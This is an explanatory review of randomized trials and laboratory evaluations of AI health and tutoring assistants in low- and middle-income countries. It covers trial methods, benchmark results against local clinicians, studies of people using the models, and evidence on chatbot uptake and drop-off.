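# Randomized trials of AI assistants in low-income settings: benefit, harm and what laboratory tests predict

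## From a model's answer to a person's outcome: terms and methods

An AI assistant is software that uses a language model to answer questions, tutor or advise people. Companies, charities and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America now offer such assistants to pupils, farmers, shopkeepers, patients and health workers, often where trained people are scarce. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a report on a trial in Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The language model in that trial cost about four US cents per patient, which helps explain the interest in these assistants.

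Developers have plenty of evidence that the models inside AI assistants can pass exams and answer written cases well, but there is much less evidence that the assistants leave people better educated, healthier or richer. The best evidence on these outcomes comes from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets an assistant, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to it.

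### The chain

For an assistant to do good on a large scale, five things have to happen:

1. The model answers well.
2. The intended people reach the assistant and use it.
3. They understand the answer and act on it.
4. The action changes an outcome, such as a test score, a harvest or a recovery.
5. The effect survives when a pilot in a few schools or clinics becomes a service for a much larger population.

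If any step between a model's answer and a person's outcome fails, the other steps do little good. *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* (Lorvo, 2026) gives the example of a flood forecast: a very accurate prediction has little value if it does not reach households in time and in a form they can act on. Lorvo writes for J-PAL, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a network of researchers who run randomized trials of social programmes.

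Some invented figures show why the model is often the wrong place to look for improvement. Say that 90 percent of an assistant's answers are good, 40 percent of the intended people use it, and half of those act on what they read. Then about 18 percent of the intended people act on a good answer. A perfect model would raise that to 20 percent. Doubling use would raise it to 36. (The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, arranges evaluation in four levels along similar lines in its *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).)

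### What a laboratory evaluation covers

A laboratory evaluation tests a model, or people using it, outside normal use. It usually consists of exam questions or vignettes (written descriptions of invented or past cases), marked against an answer key or by a panel of experts. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda, put them to five models, and compared the answers with those of local clinicians. This is much closer to field conditions than an American licensing exam, but it still tests only answers, because no patient's care depended on them.

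A vignette only partly tests even the quality of a model's answer, because someone has already put the patient's problem into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Doctors close the gap by taking a history, which a vignette supplies to the model. To show how much the history matters, the paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and history alone agreed with the one finally accepted in 66 cases.

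Laboratory tests can also include people, and the results change a good deal when they do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, a high-income country. Some had a model to help them, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models, all now superseded, named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when working alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, and the control group did better than that. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict which scenarios people would get wrong. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the problem to unstated assumptions about how test results carry over to use, such as that the user will supply the right facts,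 rather than to bad benchmarks. If that is correct, a higher benchmark score will not help where the assumption fails.

Other links cannot be tested in a laboratory, such as whether a farmer will still open the app in the third month, or whether following its advice raises the yield. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* gives the example of clean water. A laboratory can establish what a contaminant does to the kidneys, but only a trial in real households shows whether families keep drinking treated water that tastes different and comes in heavy containers.

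### How a randomized trial works

Suppose a school offers a tutoring app to anyone who wants it, and the pupils who sign up finish the year with better marks than those who do not. The app may have helped, or keener pupils may have been more likely to sign up. Usage data cannot show which explanation is right, however much the school collects.

Random assignment breaks the connection between who a person is and what they get. J-PAL's example is an Indonesian scheme that sold subsidized rice to poor households, who were getting only about a third of the benefit due to them. Researchers wanted to know whether identity cards stating a household's eligibility would help. If officials had chosen where the cards went, those with something to hide might have kept them out of the worst-run villages, making the cards look more effective than they were. So the researchers chose villages by lottery.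 Any two villages will differ somewhat by chance, but these differences even out over many villages, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much remains. The cards worked, and the government went on to issue them to 15.5 million households, a scale few pilots reach.

The control group is the people who do not get the intervention being tested, though they usually get something. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the control clinicians used the same electronic medical record with the assistant switched off. In AI trials the comparison can also change partway through, because people in the control group may start using a public chatbot on their own phones. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) warns that many trials will then compare an AI assistant with other AI that people have quietly adopted. A small effect in such a trial would mean that the assistant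 added little to what people already had, not that AI was useless.

Trials often have to randomize groups rather than individuals, which makes them cluster-randomized trials. In Kenya, the clusters were clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly gave the assistant to 52 officers and withheld it from 51, and each of the 9,691 patients was assigned to the same group as their clinician. If the researchers had randomized patients individually, clinicians could have used what they learned from the assistant when treating patients in the control group. Economists call this a spillover, and it can also happen in schools and villages when classmates share a login or neighbours pass on advice. Randomizing clusters prevents most spillovers, but one clinician's patients resemble each other, so each additional patient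 adds less information than a patient drawn independently would. The Kenyan researchers planned for one and a half times as many patients to compensate.

### Confidence intervals

Repeating a trial would give a slightly different estimate of the effect. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions. In practice, readers can treat the interval as the set of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

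The main outcome in Kenya was treatment failure within 14 days: the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. It befell 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so 0.77 means that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant. (The raw percentages lean slightly the other way, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. At the busiest one, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 401 saw one without.)

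The interval runs from odds 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Because it includes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no difference, the result is not statistically significant. That does not show that the assistant made no difference, though people routinely read it that way. In absolute terms, the data fit anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large harm on this outcome is unlikely, and a modest benefit is quite possible.

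### Effects in standard deviations

Education trials use different tests, and a ten-point gain on one may be equivalent to a three-point gain on another. Researchers therefore divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the average.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) illustrate this conversion in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates in the United States, again a high-income comparison, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with AI either allowed or forbidden. All then took a test without AI. Those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, reported as 0.28 SD, which implies that the control group's SD was about 26 points. A gain of 0.28 SD would move the median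 student to about the 61st percentile.

Converting SDs into months of schooling needs care, because a short test on one freshly studied topic is far easier to improve on than a broad exam, and SDs from the two are not comparable. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 0.15 SD on an end-of-semester exam in a programming course and equates it with as much as six to nine months of additional schooling "by some estimates". At that rate, the American students would have gained 11 to 17 months from a single session, which they obviously did not.

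### The offer and the use

Take 100 students whom a trial offers an AI tutor, and a control group without it. Fifty of the 100 use the tutor and gain 0.4 SD each. The other fifty never open it and gain nothing. The average gain across everyone offered the tutor is

0.5 × 0.4 SD + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2 SD.

The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered the assistant, whether or not they used it. A ministry deciding whether to offer an AI tutor to every school needs this number, because some students will never open the tutor.

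A student who fully intends to use the tutor wants the effect among users, also known as treatment on the treated. The tempting way to get it is to compare the fifty users with the fifty non-users, and this is wrong. If the users were stronger students who would have scored 0.3 SD above the rest anyway, the comparison yields 0.7 SD and credits the tutor with their head start. The sound way starts from the randomized comparison and divides by the share who used the tutor:

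0.2 SD ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 SD.

J-PAL's teaching guide *Threats and Analysis* describes the intent-to-treat effect as diluted by people who did not take up the programme. Dividing by the take-up rate removes that dilution. If some of the control group also use the tutor, the divisor becomes the difference in use between the groups. With 50 percent use among those offered it and 10 percent among controls, the intent-to-treat effect would be 0.16 SD, and 0.16 ÷ 0.4 again gives 0.4 SD. Strictly, that figure then describes the students who used the tutor because they were offered it.

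This calculation assumes that the offer changes scores only by getting people to use the tutor. Suppose the non-users each gain 0.1 SD because classmates explain what they have learned. The intent-to-treat effect rises to 0.25 SD, and dividing it by the share who used the tutor gives 0.5 SD, which is too high by a quarter. The estimate is also too high if a teacher, pleased to be in a trial, prepares better lessons for the whole class. Randomization does not prevent either problem, so researchers have to defend the assumption using the details of the setting. It looks fairly safe in Contractor and Reyes's laboratory, because students worked at screened computers while a proctor watched. About 70 percent of those allowed AI used it and almost none of the others did, which puts the effect among users at about 0.4 SD.

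Even a sound estimate of this kind applies only to the people who chose to use the assistant. Those who ignored it may have had good reason to expect little from it, and pushing them to use it may not help them as much.

### Process measures and outcomes

A process measure records something on the way to the goal, such as messages sent, lessons completed or better clinical notes. An outcome is the goal itself. Process measures are easy to collect because software logs them automatically, and they change early. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) cautions that engagement and technical data alone cannot show whether learning, health or income improved.

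In a school, the essay a student hands in is a process measure, and what the student can do unaided is the outcome. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had AI draft their essays handed in better-rated work than the control group, but they had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote without AI. These students were only 9 percent of AI users and had chosen to work this way, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one. It still shows how a teacher who looked only at the submitted essays could overestimate what students can do unaided.

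In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and judged those written with the assistant better on every count. The odds that the clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant. Treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups, but it affected only 2 percent of patients in either group, which left little room to show an improvement. Better notes may still be useful, but a charity that reported only the notes would have given its donors the wrong impression that the trial had shown better outcomes for patients.

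### The countries, and how few trials there are

The World Bank sorts countries each July by gross national income per person. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the upper limits as $1,175 for low-income countries, $4,635 for lower-middle-income and $14,375 for upper-middle-income. Countries below the top limit are called low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which include both Sierra Leone and Turkey. Sierra Leone and Rwanda are low-income, according to ASPNR's *World Bank Low-Income and Lower-Middle-Income Countries*, a radiology society's copy of the previous year's list. Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, where much of the trial evidence comes from, are lower-middle-income, so results from Nairobi or Lagos may not hold in a poorer country.

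A country can change income group because its statistics are revised. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census lowered its estimated population, which raised its estimated income per head.

Few trials of generative AI in LMICs have been completed. In February 2026, J-PAL said that finished studies of AI programmes in general were scarce, though many more are coming. The Center for Global Development reports that interventions using some form of AI are on track to make up one in five trials in the main economics registries, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The share is lower in LMICs but rising as steeply. Medical trials are spread more unevenly across countries. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 AI studies on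 ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Africa, South America and South Asia together hosted under 5 percent of those with a known location. That count probably misses some African work, since the Kenyan researchers registered theirs with a Pan-African registry instead.

Completed trials often report on models that are already old. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that randomized trials of medical language models tested systems a median of 21 months old, and that 62 percent of the trials tested a system whose developer had stopped issuing new releases. Only half specified the model version. The Kenyan clinicians used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in the spring and summer of 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians would not necessarily follow it more often. Findings about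 whether clinicians follow a model's advice may well stay relevant longer than findings about the quality of that advice.

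## What laboratory tests said the assistants could do

Whether an assistant helps people depends first on the quality of its answers. Most of the careful studies of answer quality in low- and middle-income countries concern medicine. Two studies, in Rwanda and Kenya, compared models with local clinicians on written cases. Two others gave a model to doctors in Pakistan and to health workers in Nigeria, and checked whether their answers improved. The results clearly favoured the models in all four studies.

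### From a health worker's question to a score out of five

The Rwandan study by Rutunda and colleagues illustrates how researchers arrive at such a result. Rwanda's community health workers have little formal medical training, but they treat common illnesses and decide whom to send to a clinic. In December 2024 the researchers trained 101 of them to describe a case in a fixed order: how the patient presented, the background, the worker's view of the problem, what the worker had done, and any question for a clinician. Over three weeks the workers recorded cases on smartphones in Kinyarwanda. One case involved a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who had been speaking loudly at a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The worker had taken her somewhere quiet and wanted to know what else to do.

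Six nurses listened to all 7,143 recordings and rejected 1,534. Linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then wrote replies, as they might for an advice line, and five models answered the same questions. In the paper's example, the clinician's reply about the distressed woman is a single paragraph that suggests post-traumatic stress disorder and referral to a psychiatrist. The reply from Google's Gemini 2 Flash is several hundred words long. It first suggests water, a comfortable place to sit and a breathing exercise, then covers referral, food and confidentiality.

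Six senior doctors marked the replies to a random sample of 524 questions. They marked each reply from 1 to 5 on 11 items, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, the likelihood and severity of harm, and fit with conditions in Rwanda. Two doctors marked each reply separately, then discussed any item on which they were more than a point apart. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not settle their differences. A model's score is the average of its marks over all items and questions.

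Averaging scores makes models easy to rank, but it can hide a dangerous reply. A reply with full marks on ten items and a 1 for severity of harm would average 4.6, slightly above the best model's overall score in Rwanda. A safety assessment should look at the harm items separately, and at the worst replies as well as the typical ones.

### Scores in Rwanda and Kenya

The five models in the Rwandan study date from late 2023 to early 2025. On questions in English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53 and its smaller o3-mini 4.49. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99, but both still outscored the clinicians. General practitioners averaged 0.83 points below Gemini. They did fairly well at avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) and badly at including everything important (3.38), as would be expected from short replies.

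The doctors marked 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron produced nothing usable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. That is a small drop for a language with far less training text, though four models and 105 questions are a small sample.

A model's reply cost about a third of a US cent in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda cost more because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models split Kinyarwanda into more tokens. The researchers paid general practitioners $5.43 per reply and nurses $3.80, probably more than a routine service would pay.

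Checking the model's replies costs far more than generating them. The senior doctors received $9.17 for each question they marked. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, 250 days a year, expert marking at a tenth of that rate would cost over $13 million a year, and the model's replies would cost about $66,000.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in Kenya, which used newer models and showed a wider gap. Nurses in three counties wrote the cases, and 51 medical graduates, most with less than a year's experience, answered them by hand. In July and August 2025 the researchers tested GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. Six family physicians then marked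 replies to 507 cases without being told who had written each reply. For agreement with medical guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models 4.25 to 4.72. For leaving out nothing critical, the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. For severity of possible harm, where a high mark means little harm, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68. The gap was this wide even though the researchers had already removed 231 of the clinicians' poorest or least complete replies.

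Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers set the task. They told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. They asked the clinicians to advise a nurse, who would already know the basics. The median clinician's reply was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A marker looking for omissions will find more in a shorter reply. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against taking the scores as proof that the models would perform better in a real clinic, because a doctor's brief reply may reflect which drugs are in stock and what the patient can afford.

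The physicians also agreed with each other rather poorly. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between markers, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' replies, depending on the item, and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' replies. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all marks are 4s and 5s, so the models' figures exaggerate the disagreement. Even considerable disagreement would not erase a gap of 1.5 points, but it might change how the models rank against each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rely less on individual judgement by building the test from Kenya's national guidelines.

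### What a written case supplies

A model given a written case does not have to take a history, and the researchers also tried to make sure that the history was complete. The Rwandan workers were told to include every essential detail, and the nurses rejected recordings that gave a clinician too little information. In Kenya, clinicians removed incomplete cases before the test began. An assistant in daily use would receive many incomplete questions of the kind removed from these tests, and would have to answer them or ask for more information.

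A 2026 study by US researchers in *JAMA Network Open*, reported by HealthDay, suggests that models do much worse when information is missing. The researchers gave models each case in stages, as a doctor would meet it. Every model failed more than 80 percent of the time at listing the conditions that might explain the first symptoms, but less than 40 percent of the time at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete. Doctors find the early stage hard too. A 2026 paper in *Science*, summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, compared a model with attending physicians on 76 emergency cases, also in a high-income country. At first triage, the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases and the physicians in 50 to 55 percent. Missing information therefore makes models worse, but not necessarily worse than doctors. In both studies, the researchers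 supplied the information, so neither tested whether a model could get it from a patient.

Laboratory tests also use clearly worded questions. Rwandan workers recorded theirs in a quiet room after a day's training, and linguists then corrected the text. A local translation tool put the first 2,784 questions into English, and only 586 needed no correction. GPT-4o translated the remaining questions, roughly 2,800, and linguists left 2,711 of them unchanged. A service that relied on the local tool without linguists would have passed many errors to the model.

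Finally, the markers were experienced doctors, who could follow a thousand words of advice, spot a mistake and ignore whatever did not apply. A community health worker with a sick child in front of her may not be able to do any of this. The tests also stopped after one question and one reply. Gemini's advice about the woman at the commemoration ended with a question about what services were available nearby, which the test left unanswered.

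### Doctors and health workers with a model to consult

The Pakistani study tested doctors using a model, rather than the model alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomized trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 licensed doctors, of whom 58 finished. Each had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. One group, chosen at random, could consult GPT-4o, released in 2024, in addition to the usual sources. The control group could use anything except a language model, including Google without its AI summaries, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. Experts graded the possible diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

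Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent, and those without it scored 42.6 percent. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), which is large for an aid to doctors. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

However, LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, reports that doctors did better than the model in 31 percent of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed.

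All the doctors, including the control group, had first completed 20 hours of training in using AI and recognizing its errors. The trial shows that access to GPT-4o helps doctors who have had this training. It cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the training is critical, because it had no group of untrained doctors with GPT-4o.

An American trial, a high-income comparison, gives some reason to think the circumstances matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors with GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a median score of 76 percent, and doctors with conventional resources had 74 percent. The interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have prompted the model badly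 or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. Training might explain why the results differed between the two countries, as might the Pakistani control group's much lower score, which left far more room for improvement.

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Nigerian study in which 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answered health questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the answers written with ChatGPT as more accurate, complete, empathetic and trustworthy. The patients' ratings are useful because patients have to act on what they are told. But the study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than the Pakistani trial. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because people may trust a fluent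 wrong answer as readily as a right one.

### When members of the public ask the questions

In Bean and colleagues' British experiment, participants played the patient, with no professional to help them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. Three groups each talked to a different assistant (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024), while a control group mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

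The table shows the results alongside those of the two trials with doctors. The tests used different cases and marking schemes, so only comparisons within a row are valid.

| Test | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani doctors, GPT-4o: mean score | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| American doctors, GPT-4: median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| British public, three models from 2024: named a relevant condition | a little under half | under 34.5% | 94.9% |

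The model alone outperformed unaided doctors. Pakistani doctors who used it closed about 70 percent of that gap, and American doctors roughly a tenth. In Britain, the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using a model. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3 percent of cases. Participants chose correctly about 43 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

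Bean and colleagues found that when users described the problem in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, far less often than when the models received the full scenario. About half of those correct suggestions did not appear in the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, so users were barely able to tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

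The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and more symptoms emerged later in only seven of those. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the reply. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave a user in Britain a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

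Developers sometimes avoid the cost of recruiting people by having another language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than real people, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, told Science News that "people struggle to get useful advice from" AI assistants.

It is hard to say whether the public would fare better or worse in Kampala or Karachi than in Britain. Many people in those cities would write in a second language or speak to a phone that transcribes them badly, which should make the conversation harder. But a chatbot might add more for people who cannot easily search the web in their own language, because their alternative is poorer.

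### Newer models

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The *JAMA Network Open* study tested somewhat newer ones on clinical reasoning. Technology Networks reports overall scores ranging from 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, to 78 percent for GPT-5 and Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025. Current models would probably score higher.

There is less reason to expect that newer models have solved the problems that arise in conversation. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the British researchers answer the objection that their models were out of date by citing patient triage studies of newer versions, which suggest the same problems remain. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that found significant limits in how ChatGPT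 Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, handles acute problems. The Lahore researchers have registered a trial of ways to stop doctors in poorer countries from accepting a model's errors uncritically, and they name ChatGPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, in the registration.

### The prediction for the field

Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, used laboratory scores to forecast a gain in real consultations when planning a study in two Rwandan districts. They put accuracy on the Rwandan test at 73.3 percent for general practitioners and 91.2 percent for GPT-4o. They took the general practitioners' score as a generous estimate of how often community health workers make the right referral decision. A gain of 15 to 20 percentage points therefore seemed plausible, and they chose to record 800 consultations.

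The forecast makes the large assumption that agreeing with medical consensus in a written reply is close to making the right referral. The study design is a sensible test of this. Health workers record their ordinary consultations, software transcribes and translates the recordings, and a model proposes a referral decision based on whatever the patient and worker happened to say. A panel of doctors then compares the model's decision with the health worker's. Neither the patient nor the worker sees the model's advice, so the study cannot show whether anyone would follow it.

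If the laboratory results carried over in full, health workers with an assistant would make 15 to 20 more correct decisions in every hundred, omit less and cause less harm, and patients' recovery should reflect some of that improvement. The tests that included people point to a smaller gain, which depends on how well users ask questions and judge the answers, and could disappear for the public. If a model's advice is worth 18 points when a worker always follows it, but she asks for it and follows it only half the time, regardless of the case, the gain falls to 9 points. The smallest difference the Rwandan study was designed to detect is 11.8 points.

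## Whether people use the assistant, and the studies of patient chatbots

In a laboratory test, researchers make sure that someone asks the question, but a patient who hears about an assistant at a clinic may never use it. She needs a suitable phone, a connection and an assistant that works in a language she can read. She also has to think of something to ask and come back the next time she needs help. Uptake is the share of intended users who start using the assistant and how much they then use it.

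Much of the detailed evidence on uptake comes from rule-based chatbots without a language model. It is still useful, because people may lack a phone, money for data or free time however good the model is.

### From owning a phone to sending a message

Some patients cannot use an assistant because they lack a suitable phone. *Conversational mHealth Platform Designed to Support Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* (Richardson, Vorster and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that reminded patients at a small South African clinic to take their pills. Only 49 of the 146 tuberculosis patients screened, or 34 percent, had a phone that could run WhatsApp, while national smartphone ownership was 71 percent in 2023. The gap may arise partly because the clinic is rural, tuberculosis mostly affects poorer people, and the researchers did not count shared phones. They also built a text-message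 version for patients without a smartphone, but only two people signed up.

Users also need mobile data. The South African researchers sent each user about a gigabyte of WhatsApp data a month. In the week after a top-up, patients were 3.4 percentage points more likely to respond on a given day (confidence interval 0.1 to 6.7). The increase was 10.5 points among those who joined in 2023. Even people who can afford data may not have a usable signal. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a Chinese health assistant in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, where only four of ten consultations reached the end. The engineers then made the assistant shorten its replies on slow connections and store material on the phone. In the main trial, 31 of 2,202 people dropped out because of network failures.

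Language also excludes people. Cambridge researchers reviewed 54 studies of language technology for public health in Africa and found that most of the tools worked in only a few languages, mainly English and French (allAfrica, *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*). The South African chatbot started in English, which is usually a second or third language for people around the clinic, and added Afrikaans and isiXhosa five months later.

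The South African pilot enrolled only people who could read and answer messages, but being able to read is not always enough to use a chatbot. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) reviews four health chatbot pilots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria. Everyone in the Peruvian pilot had a phone and data, yet several could not operate the chatbot. Speech may help. In Li and colleagues' Beijing pilot, 12 of the 20 people preferred a voice interface, which the researchers link to age and low literacy.

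Some people do not know how to start using a chatbot. Older people in Li and colleagues' design workshops worried that they would give it the wrong information and spoil the consultation. Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors*, invited 1,498 eligible adults in rural Karnataka, southern India, to receive diabetes-prevention messages on WhatsApp, and 416 declined. Health workers guided the others through the sign-up, but 34 of the 541 people in one group still did not complete it. That loss is fairly small, so programmes that report only how many people signed up will look successful at this stage.

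### The second week

Many more users leave after starting. In *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 1,293 parents and carers who joined ParentText in 2021 and early 2022. ParentText is a 38-day programme that aims to prevent violence against children by teaching parenting skills through automated messages. The table shows the share of those enrolled who were still active.

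| Day | Jamaica (1,114 people) | Malaysia (82) | Philippines (97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.0% | 67.9% | 37.3% |
| 7 | 18.9% | 51.3% | 13.3% |
| 14 | 7.8% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

The median participant stayed for two days and finished one of roughly twenty modules. Across the three countries, 93.8 percent completed less than a quarter of the content. Klapow and colleagues propose the term "effective access" for the chance to receive more than a token amount of a programme, as distinct from enrolling in it. By that measure, ParentText reached about 80 of the 1,293 people who enrolled. Malaysia probably did better partly because a government family agency recruited its own staff and past participants in its programmes.

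Nobody knows how much of ParentText a parent needs, and some may have learned enough in two days. But in interviews, parents mostly blamed their limited use on a lack of time and the chatbot's design. The researchers interviewed only 18 parents, none of them in Jamaica, where most participants lived.

ParentText's design made it hard for parents to return. It sent three messages a day and moved on to the next lesson whether or not the parent had finished the last one. If she stopped to cook, the chat timed out after 15 or 20 minutes, and she might have to start again. ParentText also failed to understand replies that did not match the expected wording, sometimes because of an apostrophe. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger restricted the automated messages it could send to people who had stopped replying, so the programme could do little to bring them back.

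A language model would solve the wording problem. The six specialists who reviewed ParentText rated natural language processing as one of the least feasible improvements, but it is now one of the easiest. Their other main recommendations, none of which needs a better model, were to send one message a day, let parents set their own pace, and use reminders that the platforms had approved in advance.

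Patients kept using the South African chatbot for much longer. About 80 percent reported on their pills each day at the start of treatment, and among those who joined in 2023 the share settled at around half for the remaining months. These patients had a serious illness and a daily task, a fieldworker had signed them up in person, and they earned mobile data for reporting. Reminders may have helped too. In February 2023 the chatbot became able to message patients who had gone quiet, and average daily use rose from 37 percent in January to 50 percent. But the Afrikaans and isiXhosa versions were introduced in the same month, so the rise can't be attributed to the reminders alone.

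Even this relatively successful chatbot reached few of the patients it was meant for. Of the clinic's 174 eligible patients, 42 enrolled. If half of those 42 responded on a typical day, that was about 12 percent of eligible patients.

### When access is not the problem

Most of these obstacles were absent in a trial in the United States, a high-income country. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily catch-up session. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each exercise. The tutor asks guiding questions and does not give answers. The other grades continued with their usual lessons, which often included practice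 software without an AI tutor. The trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026.

Pupils in the chosen grades used the practice site for an average of about 30 minutes a week, and those still attending the sessions in the second year averaged 45. They used the tutor, Khanmigo, much less. In the second year the researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils to the exercises they were doing. Although 96 percent had written to Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

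Most of the messages were either bare answers to Khanmigo's questions (about 39 percent) or clicks on suggested prompts (24 percent). Only 14.5 percent asked a mathematical question or contained a step of reasoning. Some of the rest were unrelated to mathematics, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote.

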